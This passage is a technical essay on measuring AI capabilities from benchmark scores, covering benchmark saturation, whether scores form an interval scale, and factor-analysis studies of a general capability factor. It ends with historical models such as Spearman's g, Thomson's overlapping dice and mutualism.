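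Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. The largest, 0.22, is in AMC23, a mathematics contest with only 40 questions, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has a gap of 0.17. It is unclear how often real improvements go undetected because of such gaps. Under the logistic model this cannot happen, because any rise in capability improves an AI model's chances on every question. It is more likely when training teaches a specific technique that easier problems do not require and that does not help solve harder ones. An unchanged score on a small test is therefore weak evidence that the AI model did not improve.

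### How fast benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated. Private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks.

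Their index takes the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, divides it by the standard error of that difference to get R, and calculates exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that chance could easily account for the differences among the top five models, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error. If the best model scores 96% and the fifth 93% on a test of 400 questions, the index is 0.84 with their method but only 0.03 with the actual number of questions. When they tried the actual numbers, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, so "nearly half" is a rough figure.

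Even a new test can become too easy for the best models within weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected its questions in August 2026 so that scores would fall between 46.9% and 74.6%. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above that range. Scores ranged from 0% to 91.6%, so the test could still separate models in general, but it had less room at the top for comparing a leading model with its predecessor.

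Developers often stop reporting a benchmark once it saturates. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. It adds that developers may also omit a test because of cost or strategy.

When scores bunch together, the correlations between benchmarks also weaken, because chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. Suppose the true correlation between two tests is 0.9, one test is free of chance error, and the other has 200 questions. If models' true scores on the second test average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed correlation will be about 0.85. If they average 97% with a standard deviation of 1 point, it will be about 0.57, even though the true correlation is still 0.9.

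Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and suggested that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. The correlation could be low partly because HumanEval scores are bunched together. Scores can also bunch well below 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work on which models score between 60% and 90%, with as little as 3 points separating the top 15. Anyone who estimates a common factor from bunched scores may mistake the loss of information for a change in how abilities are related.

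### Whether equal intervals exist

Even if an evaluator corrected for all of these effects, a more basic objection would remain. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which equal differences always represent equal amounts of the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its Capabilities Index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

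According to Lewis, the intervals come from the choice of curve rather than from the data. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. With the straight line, rises from 50% to 60% and from 80% to 90% on the same test are equal advances, but with the logistic curve the second is twice as large. The logistic model also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but cannot establish the distances between them.

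Evaluators could try to build benchmarks with identical slopes, so that one unit of capability always meant the same change in the log-odds of a correct answer. Lewis replies that such benchmarks would still measure only success at answering questions. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

The objection matters for claims about the pace of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* concludes that progress clearly accelerated on several measures. Lewis suggests that newer benchmarks might have produced some of this acceleration, because they have steeper slopes and focus on the mathematics,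 coding and multi-step reasoning at which reasoning models excel. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would fit the same data.

The objection still allows some comparisons when judging a single release. Lewis accepts that scores can show which model is better and, when two differences are far apart in size, roughly which is larger. Replacing the index values with ranks changes the overall picture little, since the correlation between the two is about 0.97.

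Some comparisons of gains don't require a scale with equal intervals. Any scale that keeps scores in order shows whether a score rose, fell or stayed the same. On any such scale, a rise from 50% to 80% is also larger than a rise from 60% to 70% on the same benchmark, because it includes the whole of the smaller rise. An evaluator can also compare a model's gain with the gains of other models that started from the same score on the same benchmark, which is useful when testing whether a release's gains are unusually uneven.

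Comparing gains across benchmarks is safe only when they differ greatly. Astra gained 1.16 logits on AutomationBench and 0.02 on LifeSciBench. Under the logistic model, equal advances in capability could have produced those gains only if AutomationBench's slope were about 70 times as steep as LifeSciBench's, which is hard to believe. Astra's gains on DeepSWE and GPQA Diamond are equal in points but differ by a factor of four in logits, so neither can safely be called larger. A statement such as "the model improved twice as much in coding as in science" has no clear meaning without a stated scale.

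## Estimating what benchmarks measure in common

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. To tell whether a gain is unusual, an evaluator needs to know how closely each benchmark's scores follow this shared pattern. Evaluators usually estimate this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this.

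A factor is a statistical dimension that analysts infer from the correlations among tests. A general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores across all the tests. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores follow that factor.

### From scores to loadings

Suppose 40 models have taken a math test, a science test and a coding test. The evaluator first standardizes each score by subtracting the test's average and dividing by the test's standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores does not count more than the others. If the math test has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5.

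Next, the evaluator calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is the average product of the models' standardized scores on the two. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Math | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Science | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

The simplest way to explain these correlations is to assume that one factor, g, affects all three tests:

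standardized score = loading × g + specific part

The specific part includes chance and any skill that only that test requires. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The square of the math loading is therefore 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the math loading is 0.9. The science loading is then 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and the coding loading is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7.

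A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, and their average is 65%. Studies report this average as the percentage of variance that a factor "explains".

An evaluator can also use the loadings to predict a model's scores. Suppose a model has standardized scores of 1 in math, 1 in science and 2 in coding. The standard regression method gives an estimated g of 1.21. Multiplying this by the coding loading of 0.7 gives a predicted coding score of 0.85. The residual, or actual minus predicted score, is 1.15 standard deviations. The high coding score raised the estimate of g, so the residual grows to 1.31 if the evaluator estimates g from math and science alone.

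With three tests, a single factor's good fit is no evidence that the factor is real, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. With four tests, a single-factor model has only four loadings to reproduce six correlations, so it can fail to fit.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

A correlation matrix has as many components as there are tests. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one test's variance. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to 3. An old rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

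This rule can keep spurious factors, because random data from a small sample regularly produce eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst shuffles each test's scores among the models, which destroys any relationship between tests, and calculates the eigenvalues again. After thousands of shuffles, the analyst keeps a factor only if its real eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones.

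The two rules can disagree. Krakauer had nine models with scores on all six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the Kaiser criterion would keep the second factor. But 5% of the shuffled data sets had a second eigenvalue above 1.92, so Krakauer kept only the first factor.

When an analyst keeps two or more factors, the correlations do not determine a unique set of loadings. Suppose a suite has two math tests and two coding tests. Both of the following descriptions imply a correlation of 0.74 between tests of the same subject and 0.24 between tests of different subjects:

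| | General factor | Math-versus-coding factor | Math factor | Coding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math tests | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Coding tests | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The first two columns describe a general ability plus a tendency to favor one subject. The last two describe separate abilities in math and coding. Statisticians call switching between these descriptions a rotation, and no amount of such data can show which is right. A study that reports several separate skills may therefore be compatible with one that reports a strong general factor.

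### Related methods

Principal component analysis is the most common alternative to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most total variance, including the variance specific to each test. In the three-test example, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variance, compared with 65% for the factor. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

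Readers can also misread the word "loading," because some analysts who use principal components report weights instead of correlations with the component. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the weights shrink as the number of tests grows. Krakauer's weights for five benchmarks were between 0.44 and 0.46. Multiplying them by the square root of the eigenvalue gives each benchmark's correlation with the component, which is about 0.95.

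The example uses exploratory factor analysis, in which the data determine which tests go with which factors. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst first specifies which tests depend on which factors, then checks whether the correlations fit. A common structure is the bifactor model, which has one general factor for all the tests and smaller, separate factors for groups of tests.

Item response theory, which Land and Daniel M. used to find labeling errors, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It gives more detail than total scores but needs results for individual questions, which are unavailable for many benchmarks.

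### What studies have found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), an early analysis, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Twenty-nine models is a small sample for estimating the 351 pairwise correlations among 27 tasks.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from a public leaderboard. For the journal version, they started with data on 3,862 models from March 2024 and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with typically 40% to 50% in studies of people.

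Ilić and Gignac had expected four abilities under the general factor: reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and mathematics. But the confirmatory model gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they explored the data and settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They also had to let three pairs of tests share variance beyond these factors. The final structure was therefore partly fitted to the data, and confirming it would require a fresh sample.

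The 12 tests also had limited variety. Nine came from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similarity may have inflated the general factor.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, the company whose leaderboard Zhu used, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Each benchmark's loading on this factor was between 0.77 (Humanity's Last Exam) and 0.94 (GPQA Diamond). The benchmarks included science questions, programming, instruction following and command-line tasks, so the result does not depend on a single subject.

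Epoch AI found a weaker common dimension in a broader collection of tests, which included video questions, games and computer use. The first principal component captured about half of the variance. The weights that Epoch AI lists for it are all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 to 0.30. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a very different number of factors. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, summarizing news and answering medical questions. They found eight factors, which they interpret as skills such as everyday language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. The factors changed little when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random or left out one task at a time.

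This stability shows that the solution does not depend on a few models or tasks, but it does not show that there are eight distinct skills. Some of the factors are weak. For the factor labeled social and ethical judgment, the highest loading of any task was 0.38, so the factor accounted for only 14% of the variance in that task.

Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. The correlation was only 0.28 when the average was based on principal components, and they take this difference as evidence for factor analysis. But a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86. They attribute this to a few tasks that closely resemble what Arena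 voters reward.

### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. Of 39 models, 19 had scores on all five of MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

Much of this could reflect newer models being better at everything. When Krakauer removed the linear trend in each benchmark's scores over time, the share fell to 77%, and parallel analysis still supported exactly one factor. Zhu corrected for release date and found a similar drop on newer benchmarks.

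Krakauer then divided the models into periods and used the four benchmarks with the best coverage, which meant leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The share fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers beginning to specialize, after they had all relied on larger models and more data.

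The last period, however, contains only four models, too few for a parallel analysis of four tests. In Krakauer's results for the previous period, which had seven models and four tests, the first component of shuffled data reached 64% of the variance about 5% of the time. Random shares get larger as the number of models falls, so 64% is weak evidence of a general factor when there are only four models. The scores from the last period therefore cannot show whether the general factor had weakened, or even whether there was one.

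A comparison on all five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence. The share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so part of the fall may have come from scores bunching near the maximum. When Krakauer pooled all models up to each date on the four benchmarks, the share never dropped below 90%, although the wide gap between old and new models would hide a recent change.

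After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and interprets this as a sign of trade-offs, such as models giving up some coding ability for knowledge. But removing a common component makes correlations negative even without any trade-off. For five equally correlated tests that share only that component, each remaining correlation would be −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs far from that value are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had a correlation of 0.53, which suggests that each pair shares something beyond the general factor.

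### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also assumes a single dimension, but it uses scores directly instead of correlations, so it can include models that have taken different tests. To fit the logistic formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

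The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses the same method with more convenient units.

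The index compares models that took different tests by using models that took both. Suppose Model A scored 73% on an easy test and Model B scored 27% on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. Model C took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, Model C's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's. Model A is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty, and Model B is 1 unit below the hard test's. Both are 1 unit below Model C, so the index rates them as equal.

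The link is only as accurate as the scores of the models that provide it. Suppose Model C would have scored 73% on the easy test if its developer hadn't trained it for that test. The easy test would then look 1 unit easier than it is, and Model A would look 1 unit less capable than it is. Model A should rank above Model B, but Model C's training would keep the estimates from showing this. With dozens of linking models, one such case would have little effect. But if many developers trained their models for the test, it would look easier than it is, and models without that training would look less capable than they are.

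The index fits most scores well. Its predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the index fits the scores used to build it, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

Ho and colleagues also compared the capability estimates with an outside measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. This suggests that combining benchmarks captures something useful that most single benchmarks miss.

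The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count twice as much without adding any information. A collection with many mathematics tests will therefore produce an index weighted toward mathematics.

### Separating ability from other influences

The first factor in a set of benchmark scores may partly represent something other than ability, such as model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this happens in ordinary factor analyses because they leave out size. Scaling laws predict performance from size and similar quantities but ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects a model's capabilities and those capabilities affect its scores, with some error.

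Differences in model size can considerably raise the correlation between two tests. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.72 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the tests would be (0.72 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.45.

Kearns fitted the new statistical model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. After accounting for complexity, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it no longer had a dominant factor that served as a proxy for model size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

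Whether to remove the effect of model size depends on the question. Kearns wants to identify distinct capabilities, and a factor that mostly tracks size obscures them. But if a developer makes a model larger and it improves at everything, someone judging the release would want to count that broad growth.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using their answers to individual questions in six benchmarks. They used confirmatory factor analysis to compare six structures. The table gives two of their measures. Misfit is the gap between the correlations a structure implies and the actual ones, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, for answers not used in fitting.

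| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: general factor plus separate benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

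Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, which both fits and predicts well. The most flexible structure fit best but predicted poorly, a typical sign of overfitting. A structure with unrelated factors predicted as well as the bifactor structure, so the evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks.

The evidence for the benchmark factors is weaker. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures could still fit the data well. Some pairs of questions also remained related under every structure. A benchmark's name therefore doesn't fully describe what its questions have in common.

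The second part of the study is a generalizability analysis, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43%, mostly because some are harder than others. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for how it had been tuned or prepared for use. Hardy and colleagues think the contributor's share reflects unrecorded choices about data, computing power and training. This variation is noise when comparing architectures, but it is what someone judging a developer's work wants to measure.

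Finally, Hardy and colleagues estimated how model size and instruction tuning relate to each factor. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor but no higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 0.22 lower on the general factor. They also scored 1.03 lower on the factor for MuSR, a reasoning test, although that estimate was much less stable. Developers did not assign instruction tuning at random, so these differences may have other causes, but they fit the pattern expected when training improves one skill and not the rest.

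Adjusting for these influences changed the top of the leaderboard most. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the top 10% remained in that group.

### Why the counts of factors disagree

| Study | Models | Tests | How the analysts chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then tests of fit | One general factor and one smaller one |
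| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser criterion and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | One component |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | One general factor and six specific ones |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, enough to explain 85% of the variance. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found explains 75%, so the same threshold would have required at least one more. Maimon and colleagues say they do not consider eight the only correct number.

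The choice of tests probably matters more. A suite can only reveal abilities that its tests measure, so 44 varied tasks can reveal more separate factors than 12 tests drawn mostly from MMLU. A standard suite can easily miss something. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

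The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests but only 51% with 40. But this explains little of the gap between Krakauer's 90% and Epoch AI's half. Krakauer's five tests had correlations of almost 0.9, and with 40 tests that closely correlated, the first component would still account for about 88%. The greater variety of Epoch AI's tests is a more likely explanation.

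Samples that cover many years produce stronger general factors. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5 among models of the same age. An analyst then adds older and newer models, and differences in age contribute three times as much variance as differences within each age group. The correlation rises to 0.875, even though the relationship between the two skills hasn't changed.

A single model can noticeably change the result in a small sample. Adding DeepSeek V3 to Krakauer's five-benchmark data rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, while most other models rotated it by 1 to 3 degrees. Near-duplicate models are a potential problem in large samples because one developer's choices are counted many times. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models, keeping more of the similar ones, and got much the same results.

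Missing scores can bias the estimates in either direction. Krakauer used only models with complete scores, which left out half the sample. Epoch AI filled the gaps with nearest-neighbor imputation. Haznitrama and colleagues' description of their factor analysis does not mention how they handled gaps. Filling gaps can make tests look more closely related than they are. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.6, and half of the models have no score on the second. If the analyst fills in the scores that the first test predicts, the correlation rises to 0.73, because the filled-in scores fit the relationship between the tests perfectly.

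The most useful loadings for judging a release come from models of about the same age with real scores on the same benchmarks. There may be only a few dozen such models, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis with one more factor and with each influential model left out in turn, and distrust any residual that changes much between these analyses.

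## What a general factor can and cannot show about a gain

A general factor summarizes how models differ from one another, but it does not by itself explain why any one of them improved. Large cities have more schools, restaurants and hospitals than small ones, so a factor analysis of cities would find a strong general factor, even though building a hospital does not give a city more restaurants.

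Psychologists agree that factor analysis of intelligence test scores produces a general factor, g. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, explains that they disagree much more about whether g is also a real property of the mind that causes people to do well on tests. Someone judging a model release faces the same uncertainty about why benchmark scores rise together.

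### How separate efforts can look like one ability

Suppose AI models have ten unrelated skills, and a different test measures each one. Developers work on each skill separately and raise its average score by 10 points a year. Within any year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's strength in one skill has no bearing on its strength in another. An analyst then pools equal numbers of models from five successive years.

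Within each year, the correlation between any two tests is zero. Across the five years, the averages are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points above the starting level, which gives a variance of 200. Differences within a year add a variance of 25. All ten tests share the variance between years, so the correlation between any two is 200 / (200 + 25), or 0.89. The result depends on how fast the skills improve:

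| Yearly rise in every skill | Correlation between two tests | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 10% |
| 2 points | 0.24 | 32% |
| 5 points | 0.67 | 70% |
| 10 points | 0.89 | 90% |

This example includes no general ability, yet when each skill improves by 10 points a year, the first component accounts for as much of the variance as it did in Krakauer's five benchmarks. Even if one skill improves by 5 points a year and another by 20, their correlation is 0.80.

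Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations between benchmarks. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with a few scores spread over a long period will look closely related. According to Epoch AI, this helps explain some of the high correlations for FrontierMath and for METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, even though current models differ on these tests.

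### Removing the effect of time

An analyst can check for this effect by comparing only models from the same period. They can also fit a line to each benchmark's scores by release date, subtract it, and calculate the correlations between the remainders. In the ten-skill example, either method would reduce the correlations to about zero.

In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After Krakauer removed the time trend, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the correction, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the first component explains 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9 before the correction. With either baseline, a steady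 rise over time cannot account for most of the correlation.

A rise that speeds up could account for more of the correlation between tests. Suppose the average for each of the ten unrelated skills is 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 points above the starting level in successive years. A straight line fitted to these averages is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, by the same amounts on every test. Subtracting the line still leaves a correlation of 0.44 between any two tests. Comparing models within a period avoids this problem, but Krakauer had only three to eight models in each period.

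Models released in the same month can also differ for reasons that affect every skill. If half the developers spend enough to raise all ten skills by 10 points more than the other half do, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5, and correcting for release date will not change it. Krakauer points out that correlations could also arise because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text.

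Removing the trend would also discard the evidence of a real general ability if that ability rose steadily in all models. Correlations that remain after the correction show that models of the same age differ along a common dimension, but not whether that dimension was responsible for progress from one year to the next.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of "deep" and "contingent" worlds, leans slightly toward the contingent one, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. One reason is the second principal component in Epoch AI's data. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work and computer use, and its largest negative weights are on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

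The component fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, so the company probably gave its models this profile on purpose. It could not have done so in a purely deep world, where a developer can only raise the one ability. But the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and models from one company share much more than its priorities. For example, they may have the same architecture and weaknesses in processing images.

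Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on specialized data stronger evidence. This data includes simulated workplaces for particular industries, where models practice tasks and receive rewards for success. If one ability governed everything, it is hard to see why developers would need so many of these workplaces. However, the spending only shows that developers expect specialized data to help, which could be true even if skills transfer a good deal between industries.

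Burnham's proposed test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then check whether its scores correlate with general capability. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world the correlation should be weak because no developer would have worked on the task.

This test is hard to carry out. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, the unusual tests people hear about will tend to have low correlations. The evaluator would also need to compare models of similar age, because otherwise the passage of time could produce a high correlation in either world.

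The visual pattern puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used come fairly close to such a test, and their correlation of 0.09 with standard benchmarks seems to favor the contingent world. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, and the upper end is as high as the typical correlation between benchmarks in different categories. Convincing evidence would require several such tests and a few dozen models.

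Forecasts of progress depend on which world we are in. Burnham thinks that even in the contingent world, developers could keep raising scores on all the benchmarks as long as they have suitable data and enough computing power. General progress would then depend on continued growth and investment. The worlds differ most on tasks that no developer has paid to make models better at.

### Spearman's single cause and Thomson's dice

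Psychologists have argued about a similar question for more than a century. Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single cause, which he described as mental energy. His main evidence was a pattern he called a hierarchy, in which any two tests' correlations with each of the other tests have the same ratio. If one factor causes all the correlations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. For tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first test's correlations with the last two are 0.63 and 0.54, and the second test's are 0.56 and 0.48. The ratio of the first test's correlation to the second's is 9 to 8 in both cases.

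Spearman argued that narrower factors could not produce this pattern, because tests that shared one would be highly correlated with each other and unrelated to the rest. This is true only if the narrower factors do not overlap. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping factors can produce the pattern. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), he imitated ten mental tests with 145 dice. A person's score on each test was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one test each. The other 36 each counted toward two to five tests, so no die affected more than half of the tests.

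The expected correlation between two tests in this arrangement is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. For example, a test with 20 dice and another with 21 shared five, so their expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys, then applied Spearman's own criterion, which gives 1 for a perfect hierarchy. The average was 1.04, which is possible because the formula includes a correction that can push the result above 1. Anyone who did not know how the scores were produced would have concluded that there was a general factor.

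Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, 19 dice common to all of them. These correlations differed from the first set by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that one would need to test more than a thousand people to begin to tell the two sets apart. Spearman objected, comparing the first arrangement to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson replied that the arrangement was certainly not random, but that Spearman's criterion would wrongly accept it and many others. He concluded only that the correlations left open whether general ability exists.

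Thomson later developed this into a theory in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, or bonds, and the samples for different tests overlap. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares a modern version of this theory with Spearman's, describes the two as statistically indistinguishable but says they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. *A gaggle of g's*, a more critical history, describes the "long debate" as rather one-sided, with Thomson and his supporters restating their case over many papers and books.

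The theory faces substantial objections as an account of human intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues list three from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although under the theory they should draw on few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate more closely than tests that look alike, such as repeating digits forward and repeating them backward. And brain damage sometimes causes very specific problems, whereas the theory predicts general ones. These objections don't rule out overlapping skills in AI models, which don't have to be organized like human minds.

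Suppose Test A depends equally on reading and tool use, Test B on reading and arithmetic, and Test C on arithmetic and tool use. If the three skills are unrelated and vary equally, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each test fits these correlations perfectly. If a developer then improves only arithmetic, scores on B and C go up while A stays the same. This difference could not have been predicted from the general factor, because all three tests load on it equally.

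### Skills that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism, in which skills start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a better memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. In their model, a skill xᵢ grows at this rate:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level the skill would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps skill i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, the skill's own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

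The researchers simulated 16 skills in 1,000 people whose limits for different skills were unrelated. When the skills did not help one another, the correlations between them were near zero. When they did, with every M set to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The results looked much like those of another simulation, in which the skills did not help one another but the limits were correlated. In the mutualism simulation, one person might do well because of an exceptional memory and another because of exceptional language skills, so nothing inside them corresponds to g.

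Solving the equation for the 16-skill case shows what happens when one skill improves. If a person's limit for one skill rises by 1 point, that skill ends up 1.14 points higher and each of the other 15 rises by 0.19 points. If AI models worked this way, training for one task would produce a large gain there and small gains almost everywhere else. The four explanations therefore lead to different predictions, even though all of them can fit the same correlations:

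| Explanation | Expected effect of training one skill |
|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test improves in proportion to its loading, or none does |
| Overlapping skills | Tests that use the skill improve, and the others do not |
| Mutualism | Tests of the skill improve most, and the others improve a little |
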